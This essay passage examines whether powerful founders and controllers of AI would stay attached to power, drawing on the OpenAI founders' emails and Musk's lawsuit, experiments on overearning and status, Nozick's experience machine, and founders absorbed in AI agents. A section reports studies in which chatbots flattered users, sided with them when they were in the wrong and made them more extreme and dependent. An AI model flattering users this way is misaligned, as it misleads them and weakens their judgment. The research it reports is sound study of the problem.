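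That September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's lead researcher, emailed Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over the most powerful AI. They had founded OpenAI partly to stop anyone from getting that kind of control. According to the email, Musk had said that he didn't want such control and didn't even like being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the job so that everyone would know he was in charge. Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, saying that his stated reasons kept changing. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit, and he left the board the following year.

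Musk may have wanted power and left when he couldn't have it, as many of the founders studied by Souitaris and colleagues did. Or he may have feared what a rival such as DeepMind would do with powerful AI and trusted himself more than anyone else to prevent it. Either motive would have led him to ask for control. The two would lead him to act differently only if he came to believe that someone else would make AI safer than he could, and had to decide whether to step aside.

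In a 2017 diary entry, Brockman also asked himself what would get him to $1 billion, and whether Musk was the leader he would choose. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, but he was already rich from other investments.

We have the diary and many of the emails because Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024. He accused them of manipulating him into giving $38 million and then turning the charity into a for-profit business. Lawyers in such cases search years of messages for the most damaging lines. These lines can show that a person had a certain thought or asked for certain terms on a certain day, but not how often he had the thought or whether it outweighed others, because the lawyers had no reason to present the ordinary days around it. OpenAI responded to Musk's extracts from the diary by publishing longer ones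 and said he had left out the context.

The emails have a different weakness, which is that their writers were negotiating. Sutskever was trying to persuade Musk to accept less control, so his description of Musk's demands is not neutral. The terms each man asked for are better evidence than the reasons he or others gave for them.

The trial might have tested some of these accounts. The court had to consider whether the founders' early messages created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted them removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled. Ruwitch (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay up to $150 billion, which would have gone to OpenAI's non-profit foundation and not to Musk. These outcomes are consistent with his saying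 that he was defending a charity, but also with wanting to hurt a competitor, because Musk owns an AI company. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes", according to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

In May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the jury found that Musk had missed the deadline, it did not have to decide which of the founders had been honest about what they wanted.

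## Experiments on appetite and substitutes

Musk's demands and Zuckerberg's voting shares are good evidence that both men wanted control. This evidence doesn't show whether either man would ever feel he had enough control, or whether he would settle for something that only felt like it. Psychologists have studied both questions, but mostly with ordinary volunteers and small rewards.

### Working for more than anyone can use

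In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) designed a job in which earning too much was plainly pointless. Participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. Pressing a key interrupted the music with a noise like sawing wood, and enough presses earned a chocolate. In a second phase they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take leftovers home. Some participants needed 20 presses for each chocolate, while others needed 120.

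The better-paid group earned an average of 10.7 chocolates each and ate 4.3, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). The worse-paid group earned 2.5. Uncertainty about how many they would want probably doesn't explain why the better-paid people earned extra, because they could have made a good guess. When the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied, the best number turned out to be 4, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

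Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. They found that people did about the same amount of work however fast they earned chocolates. The averages suggest that the faster earners worked somewhat less, since they made about 214 presses for 10.7 chocolates, while the slower earners made about 300 for 2.5. But the faster earners needed only 86 presses to earn everything they ate, so about 60 per cent of their work earned chocolates they didn't eat.

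Two further experiments tested the explanation. In one, participants earned jokes, which then appeared on a screen within a fixed three minutes, so anyone who earned too many could not read them all. The ideal number was about 6.6. Participants who started straight away earned 11.3 on average, while those asked beforehand how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

In the other experiment, some participants could earn no more than 12 chocolates and saw a message when they reached the limit. They could still press the key after that, but it would only play the noise. They did less work than people without a limit and rated themselves as happier. Evidently the people who kept earning did not do so because they enjoyed pressing the key.

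This result doesn't fit well with the comparison P + J > A. The extra chocolates were worth nothing, so P was zero, and the noise was unpleasant, so J was negative. A was the piano music, which was free. The participants should have stopped, but they carried on because most of them never made the comparison.

Some rich people may keep working for the same reason. If a founder has never considered whether he would prefer a life of leisure, his long hours are no evidence that he could resist it. Habit may still protect him for years. But in the joke experiment one question was enough to break the habit, and a helpful AI assistant might well ask its user how much he really needs.

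Hsee claims only that the result might apply directly to life outside the laboratory. He made the work unpleasant because he thinks most people dislike their jobs. Many founders, however, like theirs. The sessions were also short, and someone who has been accumulating money for thirty years has had more chances to notice that he can't use it all than a volunteer had with chocolates.

Some evidence also suggests that overearning is partly deliberate. *When enough is not enough*, a similar laboratory study of 153 people, found that greedier people overearned more. A follow-up survey suggested that they did so because they thought the pursuit of wealth more important, not because they minded the work less. If greed also helps people get rich, overearning would be more common among billionaires than among the volunteers in these experiments.

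### Whether people ever have enough status

Experiments on appetite for chocolate are a poor guide to the desire for admiration, because eating makes people full. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research on the desire for status in psychology, economics, public health and several other fields. They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. They exclude power, because people defer to a powerful colleague whether they want to or not, so the review provides little evidence about the power motive.

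Anderson and colleagues set four tests for whether a desire is fundamental, and conclude that the desire for status passes all of them. Satisfying the desire must improve people's lives lastingly, not just lift their mood briefly. The desire must also drive many kinds of behaviour, appear in people of different cultures, ages and personalities, and not be a by-product of another desire, such as the wish to be liked.

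Much of their evidence concerns happiness. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose standing was one standard deviation (a common measure of how far people differ) higher were happier by almost half a standard deviation. In one study, business students who gained status when they moved into their first jobs after graduation became happier, while those who lost status became less happy. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's long-term feelings better than meeting any other need in the study. Several of these results held after the researchers allowed for how accepted or liked people felt.

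A desire can matter greatly and still have a limit, as hunger does. Most of these studies compare people who have more respect with people who have less. They don't compare someone admired by a whole country with someone admired by two, so they can't show directly whether people who are already widely admired stop wanting more respect.

The better reason to think the appetite for status doesn't run out is that status depends on the people around you. Anderson and colleagues point out that a wealthy person gets no extra respect for her money from someone equally wealthy. A founder who was the richest person in her town may have no special standing at a conference for billionaires. In *Striving for superiority*, an experiment with 226 people, participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everybody did. This fits what Keynes said about relative needs.

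Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2020) asked more directly whether having more makes people want more. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they describe asking over 1,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". People with higher incomes agreed more strongly, as did people who placed themselves in a higher social class. They found the same pattern in survey data from more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions. The University of Queensland (2019), where they did the work, reported that richer people also had a stronger desire for higher status.

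These surveys can't show whether being rich makes people want wealth more or whether people who want it more are likelier to become rich. The researchers therefore also ran two experiments in which people imagined starting a new life in a fictional country called Bimboola, where they were randomly assigned to be rich or poor. The rich chose among mansions, sports cars and skiing holidays, while the poor chose among shabby houses and old cars and had half a day of window-shopping as a holiday. Afterwards, the rich group said they wanted wealth more than the poor group did. They were also more likely to say that their wealth defined them, which the researchers think explains the difference.

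Random assignment rules out selection, but imagining wealth for ten minutes is a weak substitute for having it. Someone who has just picked out an imaginary mansion may think about money for the next few questions and forget it within hours. Participants also didn't have to give up anything to say they would like to be rich. Real lottery winners had to give up leisure to earn more, and they earned less than before they won. They may well have wanted more money too, but not enough to work for it.

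The desire for status also varies with circumstances. A later article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research the same three psychologists published in 2023, in which greater economic inequality made people of all classes want more wealth and status. If AI makes its owners far richer than everyone else, they might want even more of both.

None of this protects someone who controls powerful AI from a good imitation of status. In one experiment in the review by Anderson and colleagues, researchers asked people to imagine meeting someone with either a great deal of respect and influence or very little. Those whom this made feel slightly higher in status then reported greater well-being, although nobody's real standing had changed.

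### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In this thought experiment, scientists could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences, and once back inside you would not know you were in the tank. Nozick asked whether you would plug in, and expected most people to refuse.

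He gave three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine would confine them to a world no deeper than people can make. The first reason is the most relevant to the power motive.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result you would have produced yourself. He thought people would turn that down as well, because they want to live their own lives and not have a machine live for them. An AI that runs a company well is more like the result machine than the experience machine. The factories it builds are real, so a founder who mainly wants the factories to exist has no obvious reason to refuse it. She might then stop paying attention without ever having accepted an illusion.

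For decades, philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse the tank because they valued reality. Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that many refused simply because they preferred the life they already had. To test this, he asked American students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, into which someone had plugged them by mistake. They could stay and forget what they had learned, or leave for their real life. He described the real life differently to different groups.

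| Real life outside the simulation | Would stay | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Not described | 46% | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Only about half of the participants chose to leave the machine when they knew nothing bad about the outside world. Most should have left if contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought. Describing the real life as rich and glamorous didn't lead more people to leave, although the groups were too small for the difference between 46 and 50 per cent to be meaningful. De Brigard attributed much of the pattern to status quo bias, a preference for the current situation because it is current.

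It may not be a bias, because the students who stayed would have kept their parents, friends and plans, and a stranger's fortune in Monaco is poor compensation for losing everyone you know. In the story, though, those parents and friends were simulated. Half the students would keep them anyway, which suggests that people can become attached to an illusion and stay attached after they find out.

Dan Weijers (2014) tried to keep people's attachment to their current lives from affecting the choice. More than four in five students refused Nozick's original offer. Some of their reasons had little to do with valuing reality, such as a fear that the machine would break down or a feeling of responsibility to their families. He then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, so that neither life was more familiar, and who had enjoyed the machine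 half more. The students split almost evenly over which life he should choose for the future.

Answers about a stranger are hard to interpret, because people may care more about a stranger's pleasure than about whether his achievements are real. A father might recommend the machine to a man he has never met but never consider entering it himself. Even so, the two studies largely undermine the idea that nearly everyone firmly objects to simulated lives, as opposed to leaving the life they already have.

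That objection currently protects controllers, who all live in the real world, but it may not protect them from gradual change. Nozick offers a single choice between two complete lives, and the person choosing can see everything she would lose. Suppose instead that a minister lets an AI draft her replies to a difficult colleague. This saves time, so she starts rehearsing debates with it, and the rehearsals go better than the real debates. A year later, she sends a deputy to the less important debates and rehearses in the evenings for pleasure.

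If anyone had asked her whether she wanted to live in a simulation, she would have said no and meant it. But at each step she compared a small change with her life that week, not with her life before she began. Her situation has become more like the one De Brigard described. Her preference for what she is used to would have kept her out of Nozick's tank, but it now makes her reluctant to give up the rehearsals.

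Unlike the students in his story, who learned the truth suddenly after a lifetime, the minister can see what is happening from the first week. Her colleagues may complain, or she may lose a vote she should have won. Gradual change gives people time to stop, as many who spend too long on games or gambling eventually do.

### Praise from a machine

Researchers can study a weak kind of engineered satisfaction by giving people unearned praise, though they can't build Nozick's tank. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass (1997) tested such praise on 41 people who worked with a computer on a guessing game. One group believed that the computer's praise reflected the quality of their suggestions. Another group heard that the praise had nothing to do with what they typed. A third received only neutral messages.

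Compared with people who received neutral messages, those who knew the praise was baseless still felt better, thought they had performed better, and liked the computer more. Their answers were similar to those of the people who believed the praise. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery. But the result is a reason to doubt that a controller would be safe just because he knew his admirer was a program.

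Chatbots have since made flattery much more personal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and open models from Meta and others, on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions or plans 49 per cent more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from an online forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, and the models took the user's side in 51 per cent of them. Developers have released many newer models since, so these rates may not describe current systems.

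The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read either a flattering or a disapproving reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The figures below compare those who got flattering replies with those who got disapproving ones.

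| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or a neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones, but they were still large for one short conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Among those who had read disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattering replies.

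Participants rated the flattering AI's answers 9 to 15 per cent better, trusted it more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to consult it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but made no measurable difference to how far it changed their minds about the quarrel, much as Fogg and Nass would have predicted.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from participants disliking disapproval rather than enjoying praise. The researchers also measured what participants said they would do next, not whether they came back.

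*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is open to the same objection, because it mainly compared agreeable chatbots with argumentative ones. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations about politics with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. One-sided facts made them more certain, and they enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them. An AI could therefore mislead a controller with selected facts even if he disliked compliments.

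Participants in that study also thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the argumentative one was highly biased. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study likewise called a flattering model "fair" or "honest", and its effect was stronger on those who thought their adviser was objective. The founders Schumpeter described want objective proof that they have won and would despise obvious flattery. That would protect them from praise they recognised as flattery, but the participants in these studies mostly failed to recognise it.

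A single conversation is much shorter than the minister's year of rehearsals. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to that length by following 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Another group used no chatbot.

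In a separate survey, the researchers had asked 228 people what they would want from an AI and from someone close to them. People said they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from other people than from a machine. But those who spent three weeks with the affirming chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for those who had used the neutral chatbot. By the end, users of the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. This is reasonable evidence that what people say they want from a machine poorly predicts what they will accept from it, although the survey and the three-week study involved different people.

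The feeling of being understood also grew over the three weeks, even though most pleasures fade with repetition and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. People who used the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

But they spent no less time with other people, so the chatbot had not absorbed them. Unlike the participants in the experiments on politics, they also did not reliably come to rate themselves further above the average person after being praised. When 500 other people tried all three chatbots and chose one to go on talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. The rest chose the neutral one or the one that argued with them, and those who chose the argumentative one tended to say that it gave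 the most objective advice. It would be useful to know which preference is more common among people who end up running companies.

### Flattered chief executives

All of these participants were ordinary members of the public. Chief executives might be harder to flatter, since people have been trying to for years, or easier, since they may have come to treat praise as information. For *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed about 450 chief executives of American companies, asking how often colleagues complimented them or voiced agreement with their opinions. They then compared the answers with what the companies did next.

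Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgment and leadership. When their companies did badly, they were less likely to change strategy, and the poor results tended to last longer. They were also more likely to eventually lose their jobs.

Chief executives at these companies did not receive flattery at random, so the findings may not be due to flattery alone. Colleagues may flatter a chief executive more because he is already vain, and vanity alone could make him slow to admit that a strategy has failed. Staff at a struggling company may also have more reason to please the person who decides whom to dismiss. But the findings match the experiments, in which randomly assigned flattery made people surer of themselves, so at least part of the effect is probably real.

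The flattered executives kept working. They went to meetings, made decisions and probably felt fully in charge, but the people around them had made them confident in a bad plan. In most companies the board eventually notices the results and replaces the executive, as the boards in this study often did. A founder with a majority of the votes, such as Zuckerberg, doesn't face that check, and AI could give him agreement on every subject at any hour.

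Even so, none of these executives had to choose between flattery and power. They received the praise because they held the job, so it gave them one more reason to keep it. No experiment has offered very powerful people a strong substitute for power. Some executives have become absorbed in chatbots on their own, but they are not a random sample, and nobody knows how many others tried the same chatbots and lost interest. A proper test would have to recruit willing founders or heads of government and offer them an imitation of power good enough to tempt them.

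## Case histories of leaving, returning and being absorbed

Without such a test, the best evidence about powerful people is what some of them have already done. A single case can show that something happens, and sometimes how, but not how often. If one driven founder loses two months to tools he never uses, drive doesn't always prevent that. Survivorship bias is also a serious problem, because most of these stories come from interviews and blog posts.

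### Brin's short retirement

When Sergey Brin stepped back from Google in late 2019, he planned to sit in cafés and study physics. About a month later the pandemic closed the cafés, and he was "just kind of stewing", he told a Stanford audience in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025). He felt less sharp and decided he had to get back to the office, which had closed too. When a few employees began going in again some months later, Brin joined them occasionally, then more often, and spent more and more of his time on what became Gemini, Google's main AI model. He said that staying retired would have been a big mistake.

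Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*, puts Brin's fortune at $247 billion. His return to work is weak evidence that he cannot bear leisure, because he had only about a month of retirement in normal conditions. Many people who hadn't retired were also unhappy at home in 2020, and Brin might still be retired if the cafés had stayed open.

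He had also planned a demanding retirement studying physics, which he could have done at home. Perhaps he needed company, or wanted to work on something that other people would use.

Brin later had a reason to be at Google besides filling his time, because the company was in trouble. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had caught it off guard. By 2023 Brin was holding weekly discussions of new research with employees and helping with some hiring. He admitted at Stanford that Google had invested too little in the technology behind chatbots and had been too scared to release them because they say dumb things.

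### Founders who sold and drifted

Markus Persson, who created the video game *Minecraft*, had a much better chance to enjoy his money. He sold his company to Microsoft for $2.5 billion in 2014 and bought a $70 million mansion in Beverly Hills. A year later he wrote on Twitter that "the problem with getting everything is you run out of reasons to keep trying". In another message the same day, he said he was partying in Ibiza with friends and famous people and had never felt more isolated (The Local, 2015).

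A few messages from one Saturday may reflect only a passing mood, but Persson didn't seem to want his old job back. Bailiwick Express quotes a blog post in which he complained of having become a "symbol", responsible for something huge that he didn't understand. "I'm not an entrepreneur," he wrote. "I'm a nerdy computer programmer." He was also wary of following Elon Musk into new industries, according to GameSpot's *"I've Never Felt More Isolated," Says Billionaire Minecraft Creator*.

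Persson disliked his leisure but stayed away from the company. His case is a counterexample to the assumption, often made by people who cite hard-working billionaires, that someone who dislikes leisure will stay in charge.

Vinay Hiremath co-founded Loom, a video messaging company that sold for $975 million in 2023. He left, giving up a pay package that could have brought him another $60 million, and then published a blog post titled "I am rich and have no idea what to do with my ...".

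Gerut (2025), in *Loom's founder reveals painful insecurities after selling a startup for $1 billion*, describes what the founder did after the sale. He spent two weeks meeting dozens of investors and robotics experts, until he realised that he really wanted "to look like Elon". He travelled for about six months and attempted a Himalayan climb without training. Then he worked for four weeks on recruitment for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led for Donald Trump. He found the work intoxicating, but called off his move to Washington and flew to Hawaii to teach himself physics.

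The $60 million is weak evidence of how much Hiremath wanted to leave, since he said he never needed to work again. Priya (2025), in *After selling his startup for $975 million*, reports that he no longer felt the "base desires" for money and status. His desire for glory seems to have weakened once he had some, although Russell thought nothing could satisfy that desire. The desire had probably not disappeared, given how much Hiremath had wanted to look like Musk.

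Other founders have also found success disappointing but reacted differently. Tom Grogan co-founded the British branch of the restaurant chain Wingstop and sold a majority stake for £400 million. He told Fortune (2025) that becoming wealthy was "boring". Brian Chesky of Airbnb had hoped that success would bring him adoration, but he called the company's stock market listing, which made him a billionaire, "one of the saddest periods" of his life. He still runs the company.

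Contented retirements are harder to find. The best-known one in the software business is probably Tom Anderson's. He co-founded the social network MySpace, whose parent company News Corporation bought for $580 million in 2005, and he left in 2009. He took up travel and landscape photography, and in public at least he seems to enjoy being retired. People noticed because MySpace had made him every new user's first friend, so millions remembered his face. If the founder of a payroll software company did the same, hardly anyone would hear about it.

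### Leaders who lost office and came back

Business Standard (2026) lists ten chief executives who left and then got their jobs back. Two of them run companies at the centre of AI. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he formally returned on 29 November. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, which makes chips for training AI models, on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later.

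Both absences were shorter than many people's holidays, so neither man had time to find out whether he liked leisure. Altman's case is better evidence of attachment to a particular organisation. Microsoft had offered him a job leading a new AI research team, so he could have kept doing interesting work elsewhere, but he negotiated his return to OpenAI within four days. Many of his employees were threatening to quit over his removal, so he may have acted partly out of loyalty to them.

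Huang said he couldn't wait to get back to work, but his return depended on the board. Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026) reports that the chair told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Six days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, although an independent investigation into his departure was still going on. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 per cent before the market opened that day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Investors evidently thought he was very hard to replace, though some of the rise may have reflected relief that the uncertainty was over.

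Boards usually bring a leader back because the company needs one. Apple was losing market share when Steve Jobs returned in 1997, and Disney was losing money on streaming when Bob Iger returned in 2022. Jobs had kept working in the meantime and had founded another computer company. Three others on the list, Larry Page of Google, Jack Dorsey of Twitter and Howard Schultz of Starbucks, later gave up the top job again, so even people who return to power don't always want to keep it.

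### Absorbed by ambition at Versailles

Powerful people can neglect what they control without wanting comfort. The sociologist Norbert Elias described a possible example in *The Court Society*, a study of the French court that he wrote in the 1930s and published in 1969. Louis XIV moved his court to Versailles in 1682, where great nobles whose grandfathers had raised armies against the crown competed for small parts in his daily routine. Etiquette determined who could enter his bedroom first in the morning and who could hand him his shirt. At night he chose someone to hold a candlestick while he undressed. The duc de Saint-Simon recorded how much courtiers valued being chosen, in memoirs that Elias used heavily.

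These honours cost Louis almost nothing, and they were valuable because everyone at court could see who had received them. Staying at home was risky, because when someone asked a favour for a noble who seldom came to court, the king might reply that this was a man he never saw.

Elias argued that a courtier couldn't stop competing, because if he gave up his place in a ceremony, a rival would take it, and he would lose standing that affected his pension, his career and his children's marriages. The ceremonies continued long after people had stopped enjoying them. Elias retells a story about Marie Antoinette, who became queen almost sixty years after Louis XIV died. One winter morning she stood undressed and shivering while her ladies passed her chemise along, because women of higher rank kept arriving and each had a better right than the last to hand it to her.

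If Elias is right, ambition can absorb people as thoroughly as pleasure can. The nobles got up early, watched their rivals closely and worked hard for their honours, while the king spent hours each day with his ministers and kept the important decisions for himself.

Many historians think that Elias exaggerated. Jeroen Duindam, in *Myths of Power* (1994), argued that Elias relied too heavily on witnesses such as Saint-Simon, a disappointed courtier, and that Louis tamed the nobility much less than Elias claimed. Most French nobles never lived at court, and many who held posts in the royal household served for only three months of the year. The greatest nobles still commanded armies and governed provinces. William Beik found that in the province of Languedoc the crown shared power and tax revenue with the local elite rather than crushing it.

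On this view, it made sense to want to hold the candlestick, because a few minutes near the king might win a regiment for a son, and a noble who stayed away to look after his estates could lose more than he saved. The disagreement is largely about whether the honours led to real power. If they did, the courtiers were still practising politics, only in a different place.

### The pull of AI agents

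Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, drifted after selling his company and then became absorbed in AI. He had spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, which makes software for handling PDF documents, and sold his shares in a deal reportedly worth €100 million. In *Finding My Spark Again* he wrote that he had made the company his identity and that once it was gone "there was not much left". Travel, parties and therapy didn't help, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2025 he became excited about AI, and he was soon spending much of his time with agents, AI programs that can write and test software with little supervision. In *Just One More Prompt* he recounts introducing himself, partly as a joke, as "a Claudoholic", after Anthropic's Claude, at a London meeting called Claude Code Anonymous.

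He resembles the invented founder who turned down the beach but would accept a good enough substitute for her job. Comfort had not satisfied him, but working with agents gave him hard problems and quick results. It also let him avoid what he called the "people stuff", the part of running a company he had come to hate: board meetings, demanding customers and quarrels between founders. Unlike the substitute in that example, his work with agents produced real software.

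Several better-known people have described a similar pull. Some of them use words such as "psychosis" and "addiction", jokingly or figuratively, for something they found hard to stop.

Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* reports that he has called his experience "cyber psychosis", and that in January 2026 he wrote that he had been up for 19 hours and hadn't slept until 5 a.m. He had therefore got up at about ten the previous morning, which makes this less alarming than it sounds. Reporters treated his remark about sleeping four hours a night as a joke. But when a founder boasted that a colleague hadn't slept for 36 hours, Tan replied that this was unhealthy and that he spoke from experience.

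Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who was working independently by then, said in March 2026 that he spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to agents. He felt nervous if he had not used up his subscription allowance by the end of the month. He explained in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) that he sees other people's good ideas online and has to be "at the forefront" or he feels extremely nervous. Elias's courtiers had the same difficulty, because none could safely rest while their rivals carried on.

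Agents also remove some of the usual reasons to take a break. Bhavin Sheth, who founded a small software company, told LeadDev that programmers used to stop when they got stuck, but "now you just keep moving". Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of a company that helps other firms deal with technical failures, compares agents to slot machines because a request sometimes works brilliantly and sometimes fails miserably. He told Axios that he couldn't sleep properly for months, and he thinks founders are especially susceptible. This is only his impression, but it is plausible because someone with a long list of things to build has more to gain from each request.

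#### Was the output real?

Steinberger did get real work done. He made more than 6,600 commits (saved changes to code) in January 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Commits are a poor measure of value, but his best-known program, an AI assistant called OpenClaw, clearly interested other people. He built the first version in an hour, and by the time he was interviewed on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*), more than 175,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had bookmarked the program.

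Tan's output is harder to judge. TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan* (2026) reports that his free programming toolkit, gstack, had 30,000 daily users, which suggests that at least some of his work was useful. It also reports his claim to be 90 times as productive as in 2013. That figure more likely reflects the amount of code than finished, useful software, because 90 times as much useful software would mean doing a year of his 2013 work every four days. Agents can produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

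Armin Ronacher, an experienced programmer, spent two months giving Claude instructions and hardly sleeping after Steinberger introduced him to it. In *Agent Psychosis*, Ronacher (2026) says he built many tools he felt great about, then found that he didn't use them or that they didn't work as he had expected. Building something had become so easy that using or finishing it seemed much harder by comparison.

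Pascal's huntsmen wouldn't have wanted the hare as a gift either, but by evening they knew whether they had caught one. Ronacher thought he had built something useful and only later found out that he was wrong.

In July 2025 Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber and its former chief executive, described long conversations with ChatGPT and Musk's chatbot Grok about quantum physics, which he called "vibe physics". He called himself a "super amateur hour physics enthusiast" but said he had got "pretty damn close to some interesting breakthroughs". He published no result. The experiments on AI flattery suggest one way an amateur could come to feel close to a discovery, though nobody else has seen his conversations.

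Kalanick did have some doubts about the models, however. Landymore is scornful of him in *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He's Losing It*, but reports that he thought they were too tied to existing knowledge and needed checking. AI models have improved greatly since then, so a similar project might be less fanciful now.

#### Did other duties suffer?

There is little evidence that any of these people neglected what they controlled. Steinberger no longer had a company to run, and described himself as "one dude" at home having fun. Kalanick didn't say how much time he spent on physics, and Karpathy was no longer helping to run a large AI company.

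Tan is the most relevant case because he had an organisation to lead. According to StationLM's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a summary of a podcast, he wrote hundreds of thousands of lines of code in a few months while running Y Combinator full-time. Nothing public suggests that the firm suffered. Someone who invests in software companies also has good reason to learn how agents are changing software, so some of the time he spent on them was probably part of his job.

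Other people may bear the burden instead. Ronacher maintains software that anyone can offer to improve, and he complains that strangers now send him changes that took a minute to generate and take an hour to review. They are surprised when he rejects the work, because they thought they were helping. Tired people may also do their own jobs worse. Axios cites research by the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, which linked mental strain from AI tools to more mistakes and decision fatigue. These effects matter more in a chief executive than in someone building a hobby project, though nobody has shown that they affected any of these leaders.

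#### Did they stop?

Ronacher cut back on using agents but didn't stop. Four days before he published his criticism, he described using an agent to translate a program into another programming language, and two weeks after the criticism he wrote about the agent inside OpenClaw (Ronacher, 2026, *Blog Archive for January, 2026*). He had apparently learned to use agents for chosen tasks instead of building whatever came to mind. Tan was still promoting heavy use of AI in May 2026. Karpathy's intense period began in December and was continuing when he described it in March, too soon to tell whether it would last.

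### A productive tool, not a trap

A simpler explanation for most of this behaviour is that agents suddenly became much better at writing software, and people who love writing software got excited. Karpathy had been writing about 80 per cent of his code himself, and within a few months he was writing practically none. Someone who can finish a week's project in an afternoon has good reason to do more projects. In the earlier comparison, P + J > A, the tools raised J, the value of the work itself, so people gave up leisure for it. Nobody worries much about a violinist who practises all day with a new instrument, and programmers, as Axios points out, have always stayed up all night before deadlines.

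This explanation fits Steinberger well and probably fits Tan. It fits Ronacher less well. He still considers agents "amazing and a huge productivity boost" but says that he wasted much of those two months. Both explanations can be true of the same person at different times, even within the same week. The best way to tell which one applies is to see whether anyone uses what the person makes.

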